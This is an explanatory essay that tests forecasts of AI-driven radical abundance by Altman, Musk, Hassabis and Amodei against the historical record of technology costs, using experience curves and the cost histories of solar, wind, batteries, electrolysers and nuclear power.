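# How to assess forecasts of AI-driven radical abundance against the history of technology costs

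## What do forecasts of AI-driven abundance claim?

Radical abundance is a predicted state of the economy in which energy and most goods cost a tenth or less of what they cost now. Several heads of AI companies expect AI to bring it about, some within ten years. In the usual account, AI systems come to do most intellectual work better and more cheaply than people. They then design better power plants, materials and machines, which robots build and run. Prices collapse because labour and ideas are no longer scarce.

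Forecasts of AI-driven abundance are about costs. Statisticians, engineers and historians have tracked the prices of fuels, metals, solar panels and computer chips for decades, and some of them for centuries. A reader can therefore calculate how fast a cost would have to fall for a forecast to come true, then check how often any cost has fallen that fast. This is difficult for most of the forecasts because they are phrases from essays and interviews that include no numbers.

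### Who predicts what, and by when

In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With both, and good governance, he writes, people could "theoretically have anything else". He describes a loop in which people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots then mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to produce more robots, chip plants and data centres. As data centre construction becomes automated, the cost of intelligence "should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity". Altman also says intelligence "too cheap to meter" is within reach. The phrase goes back to early hopes for nuclear power.

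Altman has been more specific and more modest in conversation. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an October 2025 episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about particular prices. Altman bet that food would get cheaper and said he would be "very disappointed" if it didn't within a decade. He expected people to spend less on health care, because cures and cheap treatments would replace expensive care for chronic illness. He did not expect AI to help directly with housing any time soon. The essay describes energy as one of the two great abundances, but OpenAI was short of it at the time. When Cowen asked what he would want more of in order to have more computing power, Altman answered "electrons". He named natural gas as the short-term source and fusion and solar as the long-term ones.

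Altman's statements in 2026 add little that anyone could measure. Gizmodo (2026) reported that he told an infrastructure summit in March that people would buy intelligence "on a meter", like water, and that it should become too cheap to meter, though he admitted that the phrase "didn't quite work" for energy. Fortune (2026) reported that he expected a "forever deflationary world" in which gross domestic product might plummet. In October, he conceded to John Collison in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) that his field had poorly explained why the benefits, including cheaper goods, are worth the possible harm.

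Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has given the boldest date. In July 2026 he told The Economist that by 2036 AI and robots will produce so many goods and services that money will no longer matter. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts the reasoning that people want money only for what it buys, so money loses its purpose once there is more than anyone could consume. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* includes the same ten-year horizon and the words "amazing abundance". Only a month earlier, Musk had said no more than that money would end "one day", according to *Despite his new trillionaire status* (Rogelberg, 2026).

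Musk has since returned to the theme twice. After a White House meeting on AI in September, he called an age of abundance the most likely outcome (Kanchwala, 2026, *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*). At Tesla's shareholder meeting on December 3, according to the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 in *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), he described superintelligence combined with humanoid robots as the only path to a good future that he could foresee, and one that might bring "universal high income". The dates and quantities given at the meeting were only for the robots themselves, with production at scale expected around the fourth quarter of 2027 on a line meant to reach a million a year. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) rightly classes nearly all of this as targets. Even meeting them all would not yet show how much the things the robots make would cost.

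Vinod Khosla, a veteran technology investor, kept Musk's date, saying that money will not matter in 2036, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg reads this more as a warning about who will benefit than as support for the timeline.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, uses the term "radical abundance", but the date he gives is for a "new golden era of discovery", which he expects in ten to fifteen years. In the interview, which Fortune (2026) published in February, cheap energy is one of the things that discovery might lead to, by way of new materials and then a breakthrough in fusion or solar power. He was even more cautious on DeepMind's own podcast, in the episode *The future of intelligence* (2025). He called fusion a "root node", meaning a problem whose solution opens up many others, and said, in the transcript at Versolexis, that if energy were "super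 cheap or almost free", other things, such as access to water, would become viable. That statement leaves open whether or when energy will become that cheap.

The most carefully argued of these forecasts hardly mentions costs. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who trained as a biologist and is chief executive of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sets energy and manufacturing aside and concentrates on biology. He expects AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in that field within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of "powerful AI", by which he means systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running in millions of copies. In a second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that such AI could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably more. Counting from January 2026, the short estimate puts the end of the 5-to-10-year period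 between 2032 and 2038.

Amodei also explains why he predicts no more than a tenfold speed-up. Cells take time to grow, experiments often have to be done in sequence, some data do not exist yet, and laws and habits change slowly. He gives nuclear power as one example of a technology that works but that regulation or misplaced fear has held back. He thinks greater intelligence will find ways round some of these limits over time, but cannot change physical laws. None of the other forecasts includes a comparable account of what might slow progress.

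### Cheaper energy, cheaper goods, cheaper thinking

"Abundance" covers three claims, and any one could come true without the others. Energy could get cheaper per kilowatt-hour or per barrel. Goods and materials, such as a tonne of steel, a loaf of bread or a house, could get cheaper. Thinking could get cheaper, which would lower the cost of a legal opinion, a computer program or a bridge design.

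Thinking is the only one of the three for which any of these forecasters quotes a yearly rate of decline. The AI Corner, a newsletter, quotes Altman as saying that the price of a given level of intelligence, once someone has achieved it, falls about tenfold a year. This rate describes what last year's quality costs this year, so a buyer who always wants the newest model may see no such saving. The figures also vary a good deal with what one compares. TeamDay's *Sam Altman*, a third-party summary of a talk, gives a thousandfold reduction in about sixteen months between two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-5.4, while a steady tenfold fall each year would give only about 22-fold over that time.

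The figures for the cost of thinking are not enough to support the claims about energy and goods. A cheaper engineer may well design a cheaper steelworks, but someone still has to build it and supply it with ore and heat. Cheap thinking and cheap energy can even conflict for a while, because data centres use electricity. Cowen suggested to Altman that energy might get a bit more expensive in the short run.

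| Forecast | What gets cheaper | Quantity | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, "wildly abundant" | Energy and thinking | None | 2030s |
| Altman, cost of intelligence | Thinking | Near the cost of electricity | "Eventually" |
| Altman in The AI Corner | Thinking, at a fixed level | Tenfold a year | Already under way |
| Altman in Conversations with Tyler | Food | "Down", by no stated amount | Within a decade |
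| Musk in Lichtenberg | Goods and services | None; money stops mattering | 2036 |
| Hassabis in Fortune | Energy, through discovery | None | 10 to 15 years, for the discoveries |
| Amodei | Nothing directly; biology speeds up | 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 | Counted from the arrival of powerful AI |

No forecast in this table about energy or goods has both a quantity and a date. Altman's bet on food comes closest, but a fall of only one per cent would win it.

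### What "cheap" can mean

Cost is what a producer spends to make something, and price is what a buyer pays. The two differ by profit, taxes and subsidies. Altman told Cowen that margins will go "dramatically down" on most goods and services, which would lower prices without lowering any cost. Those savings are limited, because if profit makes up 20% of a price, competition can remove that fifth only once. People also confuse cost and price when they quote figures. Tesla's Cybercab, a driverless car, has a price of $29,990, as Modern Robotics notes. 凤凰网科技 writes that the cost of building a humanoid robot is approaching the expected cost of a Cybercab, but readers cannot work out the Cybercab's cost from its price.

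Real cost is cost after removing general inflation. If a battery costs $100 this year and $100 next year, while prices in general rise by 3%, its real cost has fallen by about 3%. This measure works well for a single good, but badly for all goods at once. Musk expects deflation, a general fall in prices, because he thinks output will grow faster than the money supply (Fortune, 2025). If all prices and wages halved together, real costs would stay the same, because the general price level would also have halved, and nobody could afford more than before. A claim about nearly all goods is better measured against income, by how many hours a typical person has to work, or what share of their income they have to spend, to buy the same basket of goods.

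Average cost is total cost divided by the number of units, while marginal cost is the cost of one more unit. A solar farm's marginal cost is far below its average cost because it has to buy panels but not fuel. Energy analysts therefore use the levelized cost of electricity, which is a plant's discounted lifetime costs divided by its discounted lifetime output, usually in dollars per megawatt-hour. Discounting gives less weight to money and output further in the future, at a rate that reflects the cost of borrowing.

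A hypothetical solar farm costs $1 million to build and $15,000 a year to run, and produces 2,000 megawatt-hours a year for 30 years. Without discounting, its levelized cost is $1.45 million divided by 60,000 megawatt-hours, or about $24 per megawatt-hour. At a discount rate of 7%, it is about $48. Financing alone doubles the levelized cost, even though producing one more megawatt-hour on a sunny day still costs almost nothing.

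Read literally, "too cheap to meter" is a claim about marginal cost. When an extra unit costs almost nothing, a supplier may as well charge a flat fee instead of metering use. That fee can still be high, because it has to cover the cost of the plant. Altman's forecast that the cost of intelligence will converge to near the cost of electricity is bolder, because chips and buildings would have to become a minor part of the average cost. He puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At a round $100 per megawatt-hour, the electricity for a million queries would cost $34. The forecast therefore gives a usable target but no date.

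In forecasting, a base rate is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. In a made-up example where 5 out of 50 technologies became ten times cheaper within a decade, the base rate is 10%. Much of the argument is about which technologies to include. Counting only electronics gives a far higher rate than counting power stations, and a forecast of cheap energy from AI-designed reactors could plausibly belong in either class.

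### Turning a phrase into a yearly rate

A claim becomes testable once it names the good, the unit, the factor and the date. If a cost is to fall by a factor F over T years at a steady pace, then

yearly decline = 1 − (1/F)^(1/T)

For a cost to fall tenfold in ten years, it must fall by about 21% a year. A fall of 9% a year, which is the 90% drop divided by ten, would still leave 39% of the original cost after ten years, because each year's percentage applies to a smaller remainder.

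| Fall in cost | In 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half (F = 2) | 13% a year | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Tenfold (F = 10) | 37% | 21% | 11% | 7% |
| Hundredfold (F = 100) | 60% | 37% | 21% | 14% |

The same arithmetic applies to measures other than cost, such as cancer death rates, which Amodei notes have been falling by about 2% a year. After a hundred years at that pace, the death rate would be roughly 13% of today's. Making the same progress in ten years would mean a fall of about 18% a year.

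Musk predicts that money will stop mattering, and how far costs would have to fall for that to happen is a matter of judgement. A tenfold fall looks too small, because a household that now spends $50,000 a year would still need $5,000 for the same things, and people keep track of $5,000. A hundredfold fall would cut the bill to $500, which seems closer to what he has in mind. To get there by the end of 2036, the cost of the whole basket, measured against income, would have to fall 37% a year from now.

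The same procedure can be applied to Altman's claim that energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. The good can be electricity from new power plants, and the unit its real levelized cost in dollars per megawatt-hour. The factor is ten, the threshold for radical abundance, and the most generous date is the end of the decade. The claim is then that by the end of 2039, the real levelized cost of electricity from new plants will be one tenth of its level at the end of 2026. That requires a decline of about 16% a year for thirteen years. If Altman meant the middle of the decade, say the end of 2035, the required decline is 23% a year.

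He never specified a tenfold fall in price. Halving the price by the end of 2039 would take a fall of only about 5% a year, though few people would call half-price electricity wild abundance. By "abundant" he may also mean the amount of energy, regardless of its cost. Under that reading, producing ten times today's output by the end of 2039 would require growth of about 19% a year, and the electricity could cost as much as it does now.

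If the forecast is read as a claim about cost, we can start checking it against actual costs before 2039. A steady fall of 16% a year would reduce the cost by about 41% by the end of 2029. If the cost has not changed by then, it will have to fall by 21% a year over the remaining ten years to meet the forecast.

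## How do technologies get cheaper, and how many of them do?

A tenfold drop in cost over a decade requires a 21% fall each year. A few technologies have sustained that rate, but most have not come close. Researchers describe the ones that do get cheaper with two rules. One relates cost to the total amount produced so far, and the other relates it to time.

### Wright's aeroplanes

In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, plotted the cost of aeroplanes against the number built. The cost fell steeply at first and then more and more slowly. On logarithmic axes the curve became a straight line, which means that each doubling of the number built cut the cost by the same percentage, whether from 10 planes to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

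According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, Wright's hypothesis was about labour cost averaged over all the planes built so far. Later researchers mostly apply the rule to the cost of the current unit, and they have extended it from one model in one plant to the world output of whole industries. Many of them call it the learning curve. *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson 2012) points out that Wright carefully avoided that term. His caution was sensible because "learning" suggests workers getting better with practice, but factories also tend to get bigger, machines better and research budgets larger as output grows.

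As a formula, the experience curve is

cost = C₁ × X^b

where X is cumulative production (everything made so far), C₁ is the cost of the first unit and b is a negative number. When X doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^b, so

learning rate = 1 − 2^b

If b is −0.32, 2^b is about 0.8, so the learning rate is about 20%. If the first unit cost $100, the second would cost $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth $51.

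Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated b for 51 products. Their estimate for solar modules (the panels without mounting or wiring) is −0.38, a learning rate of 23%. For transistors it is −0.85 (44%), and for wind turbines −0.07 (5%).

### How many doublings a tenfold fall takes

The number of doublings of cumulative production needed for a cost to fall by a factor F is ln F divided by −ln(1 − learning rate). At a learning rate of 20%, a tenfold fall takes a little over ten doublings, which is a more than thousandfold increase in cumulative production.

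| Learning rate | Doublings for a tenfold fall | Growth in cumulative production | Years, if it grows 30% a year | Years, if it grows 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 33 trillion times | 119 | 1,053 |
| 10% | 22 | 3.8 million times | 58 | 512 |
| 20% | 10.3 | 1,280 times | 27 | 242 |
| 30% | 6.5 | 88 times | 17 | 151 |
| 40% | 4.5 | 23 times | 12 | 106 |

None of the combinations in the table reaches the threshold in ten years. At a 20% learning rate, cumulative production would have to double about once a year for the whole decade. That is possible for a product new to the market but nearly impossible for an old one.

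Steel is an example of an old industry. If output of a material has grown by 2.5% a year for a very long time, everything ever made adds up to about 40 years of current output (1 divided by 0.025). If demand then levels off, the next doubling of cumulative production takes 40 years, the one after it 80, and the one after that 160. At a 20% learning rate, costs would take 40 years to fall by a fifth and about 51,000 years to fall tenfold. These numbers are hypothetical, but cumulative production doubles slowly in any industry that has been large for a long time.

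A high learning rate therefore doesn't guarantee fast progress. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, sodium has a higher learning rate than the transistor, 56% against 44%. But cumulative production of transistors doubled about every 14 months, and their cost fell by 39% a year. Cumulative production of sodium grew so slowly that one doubling would take 58 years, and its cost fell by 1.3% a year. The 56% is a rough figure, because the researchers had to estimate how much sodium manufacturers had made before the data began. For slow-growing products that estimate is large, which pushes the learning rate up.

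### A fixed percentage every year

The other rule leaves production out. Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Other researchers then noticed that hard drives, and later many products that have nothing to do with computing, also improved by a roughly constant percentage each year, though usually a much smaller one. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write this generalized Moore's law as

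cost in year t = C₀ × e^(μt)

where C₀ is the cost at the start and μ, the drift, is the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost. A drift of −0.10 is a fall of about 9.5% a year.

The two rules look like rival theories, but for a growing industry they give the same answer. Suppose cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, so that X = X₀ × e^(rt). Putting this into the experience curve gives

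cost = C₁ × (X₀ × e^(rt))^b = (C₁ × X₀^b) × e^(brt)

The expression in brackets is a constant, and the rest is Moore's law with a drift of b times r. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimate b at −0.38 and r at 0.318, which multiply to −0.121. The drift they measured directly from 41 years of solar prices is also −0.121, a fall of about 11% a year. The two can match even when yearly output varies a lot, because cumulative output is much smoother than any one year's.

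So past data can seldom show whether Wright's law or Moore's law is right. The difference matters once growth in production slows, because costs then fall more slowly under Wright's law but keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) calculate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036 if they kept growing at current rates, so their growth must slow before then. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 (in 2020 dollars) under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible deployment scenarios.

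### How many technologies get cheaper?

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) divide technologies into two groups in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. They find that real costs have stayed roughly constant for the "vast majority", including fossil fuels and carbon capture, which has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. Nuclear power has become more expensive. In the smaller group, costs have fallen roughly exponentially for decades, by about 10% a year for solar, wind and batteries and by 40 to 50% a year for transistors and optical fibre. The 10% figure looks too high for wind, since Baumgärtner and Farmer find that the average cost of onshore wind power has fallen about tenfold since the 1980s, which is 5 or 6% a year.

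Way and colleagues do not count the technologies in each group. Farmer and Lafond list the average yearly change for 66 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware, energy and consumer goods, so their data allow a rough count.

| Technology | Average yearly change in real cost | Years of data |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 13 |
| Hard disk drives | −44% | 20 |
| Transistors | −39% | 38 |
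| Computer memory (DRAM) | −36% | 37 |
| Laser diodes | −30% | 13 |
| Polyester fibre | −11% | 13 |
| Solar modules | −10% | 34 |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | −4% | 20 |
| Primary aluminium | −2% | 40 |
| Crude oil | +1% | 23 |

Only five of the 66 technologies (about 8%) fell in cost fast enough for a tenfold drop in a decade. The next fastest, polyester fibre, fell much more slowly, at 11% a year.

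All five switch, store, carry or read information. A memory chip can hold the same data in ever smaller parts, which use less material and less power, but a tonne of aluminium can't be made with less aluminium. This is a reason to take rapid falls in the cost of AI's "thinking" seriously, and not to assume that food or electricity will follow the same path.

Even 8% is probably too high for technologies in general, because Farmer and Lafond used whatever data were available. Much of the database came from published experience curves, and people rarely publish an experience curve for a product that never got cheaper. Many of the chemicals come from a single book published by the Boston Consulting Group in 1972, so they reflect the post-war boom in plastics. Before testing their forecasting method, the researchers also dropped 13 of the 66 technologies, including crude oil, petrol, maize, cane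 sugar and nuclear electricity, because the data showed no statistically significant improvement. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a reader who treats the remaining 53 as representative of the whole economy will conclude that nearly everything gets cheaper, and will overlook some of the products households depend on most.

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, avoid hand-picked cases by sorting about five million US patents into 1,757 fields, each defined by a purpose and a body of knowledge. Among 30 technologies with measured rates of improvement, the faster ones tended to have patents that were more central in the citation network. They used this relationship to estimate a rate for every field. The average estimated rate is 19% a year, but a few very fast software fields raise it. More than 60%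 of fields improve by less than 12.5% a year, and about 83% by less than 25%. Improving by 25% a year multiplies performance by about nine in a decade, so roughly one field in six is on course for something like a tenfold improvement in that time.

One in six is about twice the share in Farmer and Lafond's data, but the two figures measure different things. Singh and colleagues estimate performance, and a product can perform much better without costing less. A new laptop, for example, can be much faster than the one it replaces and cost the same. Patents also exist only where people are inventing, so they leave out much of what households buy, such as land and haircuts. And a broad field can include a product that improves much faster than the field as a whole. The field that covers enzymatic reactions for making, detecting and copying biological molecules has an estimated improvement rate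 of only 5.6% a year, yet DNA sequencing, which relies on such reactions, has the fastest fall in the table above.

### Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries

Solar power is the best precedent for cheap energy. In 1956 a watt of solar capacity cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, according to Farmer and Lafond. By 2013 the price had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, to $0.82. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, modules cost $0.26 a watt in 2023, in 2020 dollars, which is less than a third of the 2013 price even before adjusting for inflation.

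Most of this came from better module design, automation and larger factories, according to earlier research summarized in *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026). Germany paid high prices for early panels, which gave manufacturers money for more research. Know-how then passed between Western and Chinese firms before the Chinese firms took the lead.

China contributed less to the fall in solar costs than many people think, but more than Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest. By their figures, solar electricity became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1957 and 2005, before Chinese modules reached world markets in quantity, and about ten times cheaper after that. They credit China with roughly half of the last tenfold fall, and calculate its share of the total decline as 0.05% by dividing 5 by 10,000. But successive falls in cost multiply, so it makes more sense to compare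 their logarithms. On that scale, a fivefold fall is about 17% of a ten-thousandfold one.

The cost of building a solar farm consists of the modules and the "balance of system", which covers everything else, including frames, cables, permits and labour. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that both parts have fallen by about 12% a year over the long run, though the balance of system has fallen more slowly in some periods. Modules have stayed much the same size, and builders have standardized how they install them.

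Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, partly because manufacturers made them bigger, but bigger turbines are harder to install. The cost of installation and everything else around the turbine has not fallen in nearly three decades. If that continues, wind power will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and will never cost less than about $35, even if the turbines become free. This minimum is extrapolated from flat installation costs, so a better way of installing turbines could lower it.

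Battery costs have followed a path closer to solar's. Way and colleagues estimate that they fell nearly 10% a year for several decades. Battery costs matter for any claim about cheap solar power because the levelized cost of a solar farm excludes the storage needed to supply electricity at night.

If Altman's "wildly abundant" energy is read as a tenfold fall in cost by the end of 2039, costs must fall by about 16% a year. At 12% a year, a tenfold fall takes 18 years. The forecast in Baumgärtner and Farmer is slower, at about 8.5% a year from an average of $97 per megawatt-hour in 2022 to $8 in 2050. The 2022 average is across countries, and counts small, expensive markets the same as large, cheap ones. So even if the most successful energy technology on record continues to succeed, as this forecast assumes, its cost would not fall tenfold until around the middle of the century.

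Solar power would not become cheap everywhere at once, because its cost varies about tenfold between countries. Sunshine accounts for about half of the variation, and the cost of borrowing for about a quarter. Cheaper panels help in every country, but they do not change how much sun a country gets or how risky it is to lend there.

### Does making more of something make it cheaper?

Governments often justify subsidies with the experience curve. If each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, then paying for an early doubling should bring the cost down sooner. This reasoning assumes that production causes the fall in cost. Falling costs could also cause the growth in production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

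Suppose general scientific progress cuts the cost of a device by 10% a year, whatever its makers do. Demand rises in response, and cumulative production grows by 20% a year. It then doubles every 3.8 years, and the cost falls by 33% over each doubling. An analyst who plots cost against cumulative production will find an experience curve with a learning rate of 33%, but a government that paid for an extra doubling would not lower the cost. Singh and colleagues credit the economist William Nordhaus with showing how fundamental this statistical problem is. When cumulative production grows exponentially, it is almost indistinguishable from the passing of time, so ordinary data cannot separate the effect of experience from what would have happened anyway.

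Researchers need a case where buyers did not care much about price and production did not grow smoothly. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found one in the Second World War. The US military ordered what it needed to fight, and production soared, levelled off and then dropped, so experience did not grow steadily over time. For example, output of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and fell sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour per car kept going down.

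The researchers assembled three datasets: 152 monthly series on the labour used to make ships, aircraft and vehicles, the unit costs of more than 500 military products, and contract prices in ten categories. For each dataset, they estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with experience and how much with time alone. Time accounted for about a third of the fall in the labour data, 60% in the unit costs and just over half in the contract prices. They concluded that experience and outside progress mattered about equally.

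This is good evidence that production does lower costs, but the even split is only a rough estimate. In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappears once each category has its own time trend, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out the original result. The researchers also had no product-level data on research spending, which might explain both effects. Their review of earlier work also warns about a classic case, the Liberty ships that America mass-produced to carry cargo during the war. A 1965 study credited the rapid gains in building them to workers' and managers' learning, but a later researcher collected better data on the shipyards' equipment and found that much of the gain came from investment in machinery.

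If the even split applied to solar modules, half of their drift of −0.121 would come from experience. Doubling the growth rate of cumulative production would then speed up the fall in cost from 11% to about 17% a year, rather than the 21 or 22% that a simple reading of the experience curve would predict. We can't be very confident that the split applies to solar panels, because wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in huge numbers, and Lafond and colleagues stress that the effect of experience differs a great deal between products. Still, the wartime evidence suggests discounting any forecast in which costs collapse simply because factories produce far more.

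### Where the counting starts

For a new technology, it is also hard to decide what counts as cumulative production. Atouife and Jenkins show how much this choice matters for electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. There are two main commercial types. By 2024, the world had installed about 22.6 gigawatts of the older alkaline type and only 1.1 gigawatts of the newer type, PEM, which uses a special membrane and costly metals such as platinum and iridium.

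Atouife and Jenkins ask what it would take to halve the cost of the PEM stack, the core of the machine, from $600 to $300 per kilowatt at a learning rate of 20%. Cumulative production would have to double 3.1 times, an 8.6-fold increase. If PEM costs fall only with PEM production, that production has to grow from 1.1 gigawatts to about 9.5, and buyers have to spend about $3 billion on stacks along the way. If the two types share one experience curve, their combined production has to grow from nearly 24 gigawatts to over 200, and buyers have to spend about $60 billion, twenty times as much for the same target and learning rate. For a target of $100 per kilowatt, the spending is $41 billion with separate curves and more than $890 billion with a shared one.

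Both versions are defensible. The two types need different materials and factories, which favours separate curves, but some knowledge surely passes between them. The same problem arises if Chinese and Western manufacturers stop sharing what they learn. Each group then has to go through its own doublings, so the world has to build more in total to get the same cost reduction everywhere. Most of the cost of an electrolysis plant is also outside the stack, in supporting equipment, design and construction, for which Atouife and Jenkins assume a learning rate of only 10%.

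Several of the abundance forecasts depend on humanoid robots, which present the same choice. Going from the first thousand humanoids to the first million takes ten doublings, so at a learning rate of 20% the cost would fall by about 89%. But humanoids share motors, sensors and gearboxes with the industrial robots that factories already use. If the count should include those robots, and there are, say, five million of them, then another million robots is only about a quarter of a doubling, and the cost would fall by 6%.

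## Why did nuclear power never become "too cheap to meter", and will fusion?

In the 1950s a few people expected nuclear power to make electricity almost free. Instead, reactors in several countries became more expensive as builders gained experience. Altman took the phrase "too cheap to meter" from that period and applied it to intelligence, and both he and Hassabis look to fusion for cheap energy in the long run. Existing reactors use fission, which releases energy by splitting heavy atoms such as uranium. Fusion releases it by joining light ones, usually deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen. Fission's cost history is relevant to fusion because both need very little fuel but a large, complicated plant.

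### What Strauss meant

On September 16, 1954, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told a meeting of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He gave no price or date, and in the same sentence he predicted an end to great famines, fast and safe travel by sea and air, and much longer lives once people understood what causes ageing.

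The nuclear industry later tried to disown the phrase. In 1980 a trade group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, argued that Strauss had been talking about fusion. He championed Project Sherwood, the AEC's fusion programme, but could not have mentioned it because it was still secret. The chairman of the Nuclear Energy Institute repeated this account in 2003.

In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Too Cheap to Meter*, NRC historian Thomas Wellock finds little support for the claim that Strauss meant fusion. Nothing in Strauss's papers suggests that he did. His staff's suggestions for the speech concerned the civilian reactor programme, which was about fission. Just before the famous sentence, Strauss quoted the AEC's head of reactor development, Lawrence Hafstad, who worked on fission reactors and expected industrial atomic power in 5 to 15 years. Days later, radio reporters asked Strauss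 about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors. He repeated the forecast, said the day might be "close at hand" and hoped he would live to see it. In 1955, once he could discuss fusion in public, he called it a very long-range prospect and stressed the word "very".

Strauss did mean fission, but few people who knew the subject agreed with him. Months before the speech, the AEC had told Congress that reactors might eventually cost about as much as conventional power stations. In a 2016 article for the Canadian Nuclear Society, M. J. Brown collected dozens of statements from the period suggesting that many people expected nuclear power to cost more than coal for the foreseeable future. William Laurence, the science reporter of The New York Times, was more hopeful and wrote that within a decade nuclear fuel would become so cheap that only hydroelectric power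 could compete. The power companies were annoyed. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the idea "a myth", and the trade magazine Electrical World called it a "delusion" that would make electricity bills harder to explain to customers. James Ramey, later an AEC commissioner, recalled that nobody had taken Strauss very seriously.

Strauss told his audience that he was speaking for himself, because a serious government body should not indulge in predictions. The episode is therefore weak evidence that experts as a group promise too much. It was one official's hope, and people remember it because it failed, so it doesn't show how often such hopes fail. It does give a reason to look for more sober estimates from the same organization. For a reader in 1954, the AEC's testimony would have been a much better guide to the cost of nuclear electricity than its chairman's speech.

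### A flat fee is still a fee

Strauss compared the cheap electricity he predicted to water, which he said was already "too cheap to be metered". The comparison was reasonable, but water was not free. Until 1985 New York City did not require water meters and charged owners according to the size of the building and the number of taps and other fixtures, regardless of how much water they used. The city then brought in meters to encourage people to save water.

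A supplier has reason to install meters when they save more than they cost. Suppose a water company spends $40 a year maintaining and reading a household's meter, and the household uses 100 fewer units a year because it pays by the unit. If each extra unit costs the company 10 cents to supply, the meter saves only $10 a year, less than it costs. At $1 a unit, it saves $100, which more than covers the $40. The saving depends only on this marginal cost, so it doesn't matter whether the pipes, pumps and reservoirs cost $50 or $5,000 per household.

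Many internet providers also charge a flat monthly fee for unlimited use. By Strauss's standard, home internet access has been too cheap to meter for years, but it is still a noticeable household bill.

So nuclear electricity could have met his forecast exactly without making anyone much richer. The Cleveland executive objected that fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Cheaper fuel would do little to reduce the rest, which paid for power stations, wires and staff. The power station turned out to be the largest cost of nuclear power.

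### What reactors cost to build

Analysts usually compare reactors by overnight construction cost, in dollars per kilowatt of capacity. This is what a plant would cost if its builders could finish it in one night and pay no interest. Excluding interest makes it easier to compare projects with different loans, but it also leaves out much of the cost of delay. Under an approximation that *Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026) uses for fusion plants, interest at 7% a year adds about 21% to the cost of a plant that takes six years to build and about 43% if it takes twelve.

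American costs rose the most. Reactors ordered in the late 1960s were fairly cheap, but those still under construction at the time of the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania often cost several times as much per kilowatt, adjusted for inflation. The two newest American reactors, which entered service at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, have a combined capacity of 2.2 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion including financing, or nearly $16,000 per kilowatt.

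Nuclear construction costs rose even in France, where a single state-owned utility built dozens of reactors to a few standard designs, under stable rules and central planning. In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, Arnulf Grubler (2010) reconstructed the costs of individual reactors from public accounts and found that real construction costs per kilowatt had roughly tripled between the programme's first and last reactors. He called this "negative learning", meaning that the cost rises with each doubling of cumulative production. The French national audit court published its own figures in 2012, which showed a smaller rise. By its count, costs somewhat less than doubled between the first plant, Fessenheim, and the expensive late one at Chooz.

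Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) objected that researchers had drawn general conclusions from these two countries. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, they assembled overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose much more slowly in several of the seven than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell by about half between the first imported reactors of the 1970s and the domestic ones of the 2000s. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that nothing inherent in nuclear technology makes costs rise.

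In a sharp 2017 reply, Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Grubler argued that overnight costs understate what buyers paid, because they exclude interest, which is large on slow projects. They also argued that including early experimental and demonstration reactors makes the later trend look better than it was. Other critics pointed out that the South Korean figures came from the industry and outsiders could not check them. These are good reasons to distrust the exact size of the Korean decline, but they give little support to the idea that costs must always rise. Interest would have to grow a great deal to turn a halving of costs into an increase, and Korean builders were generally quick.

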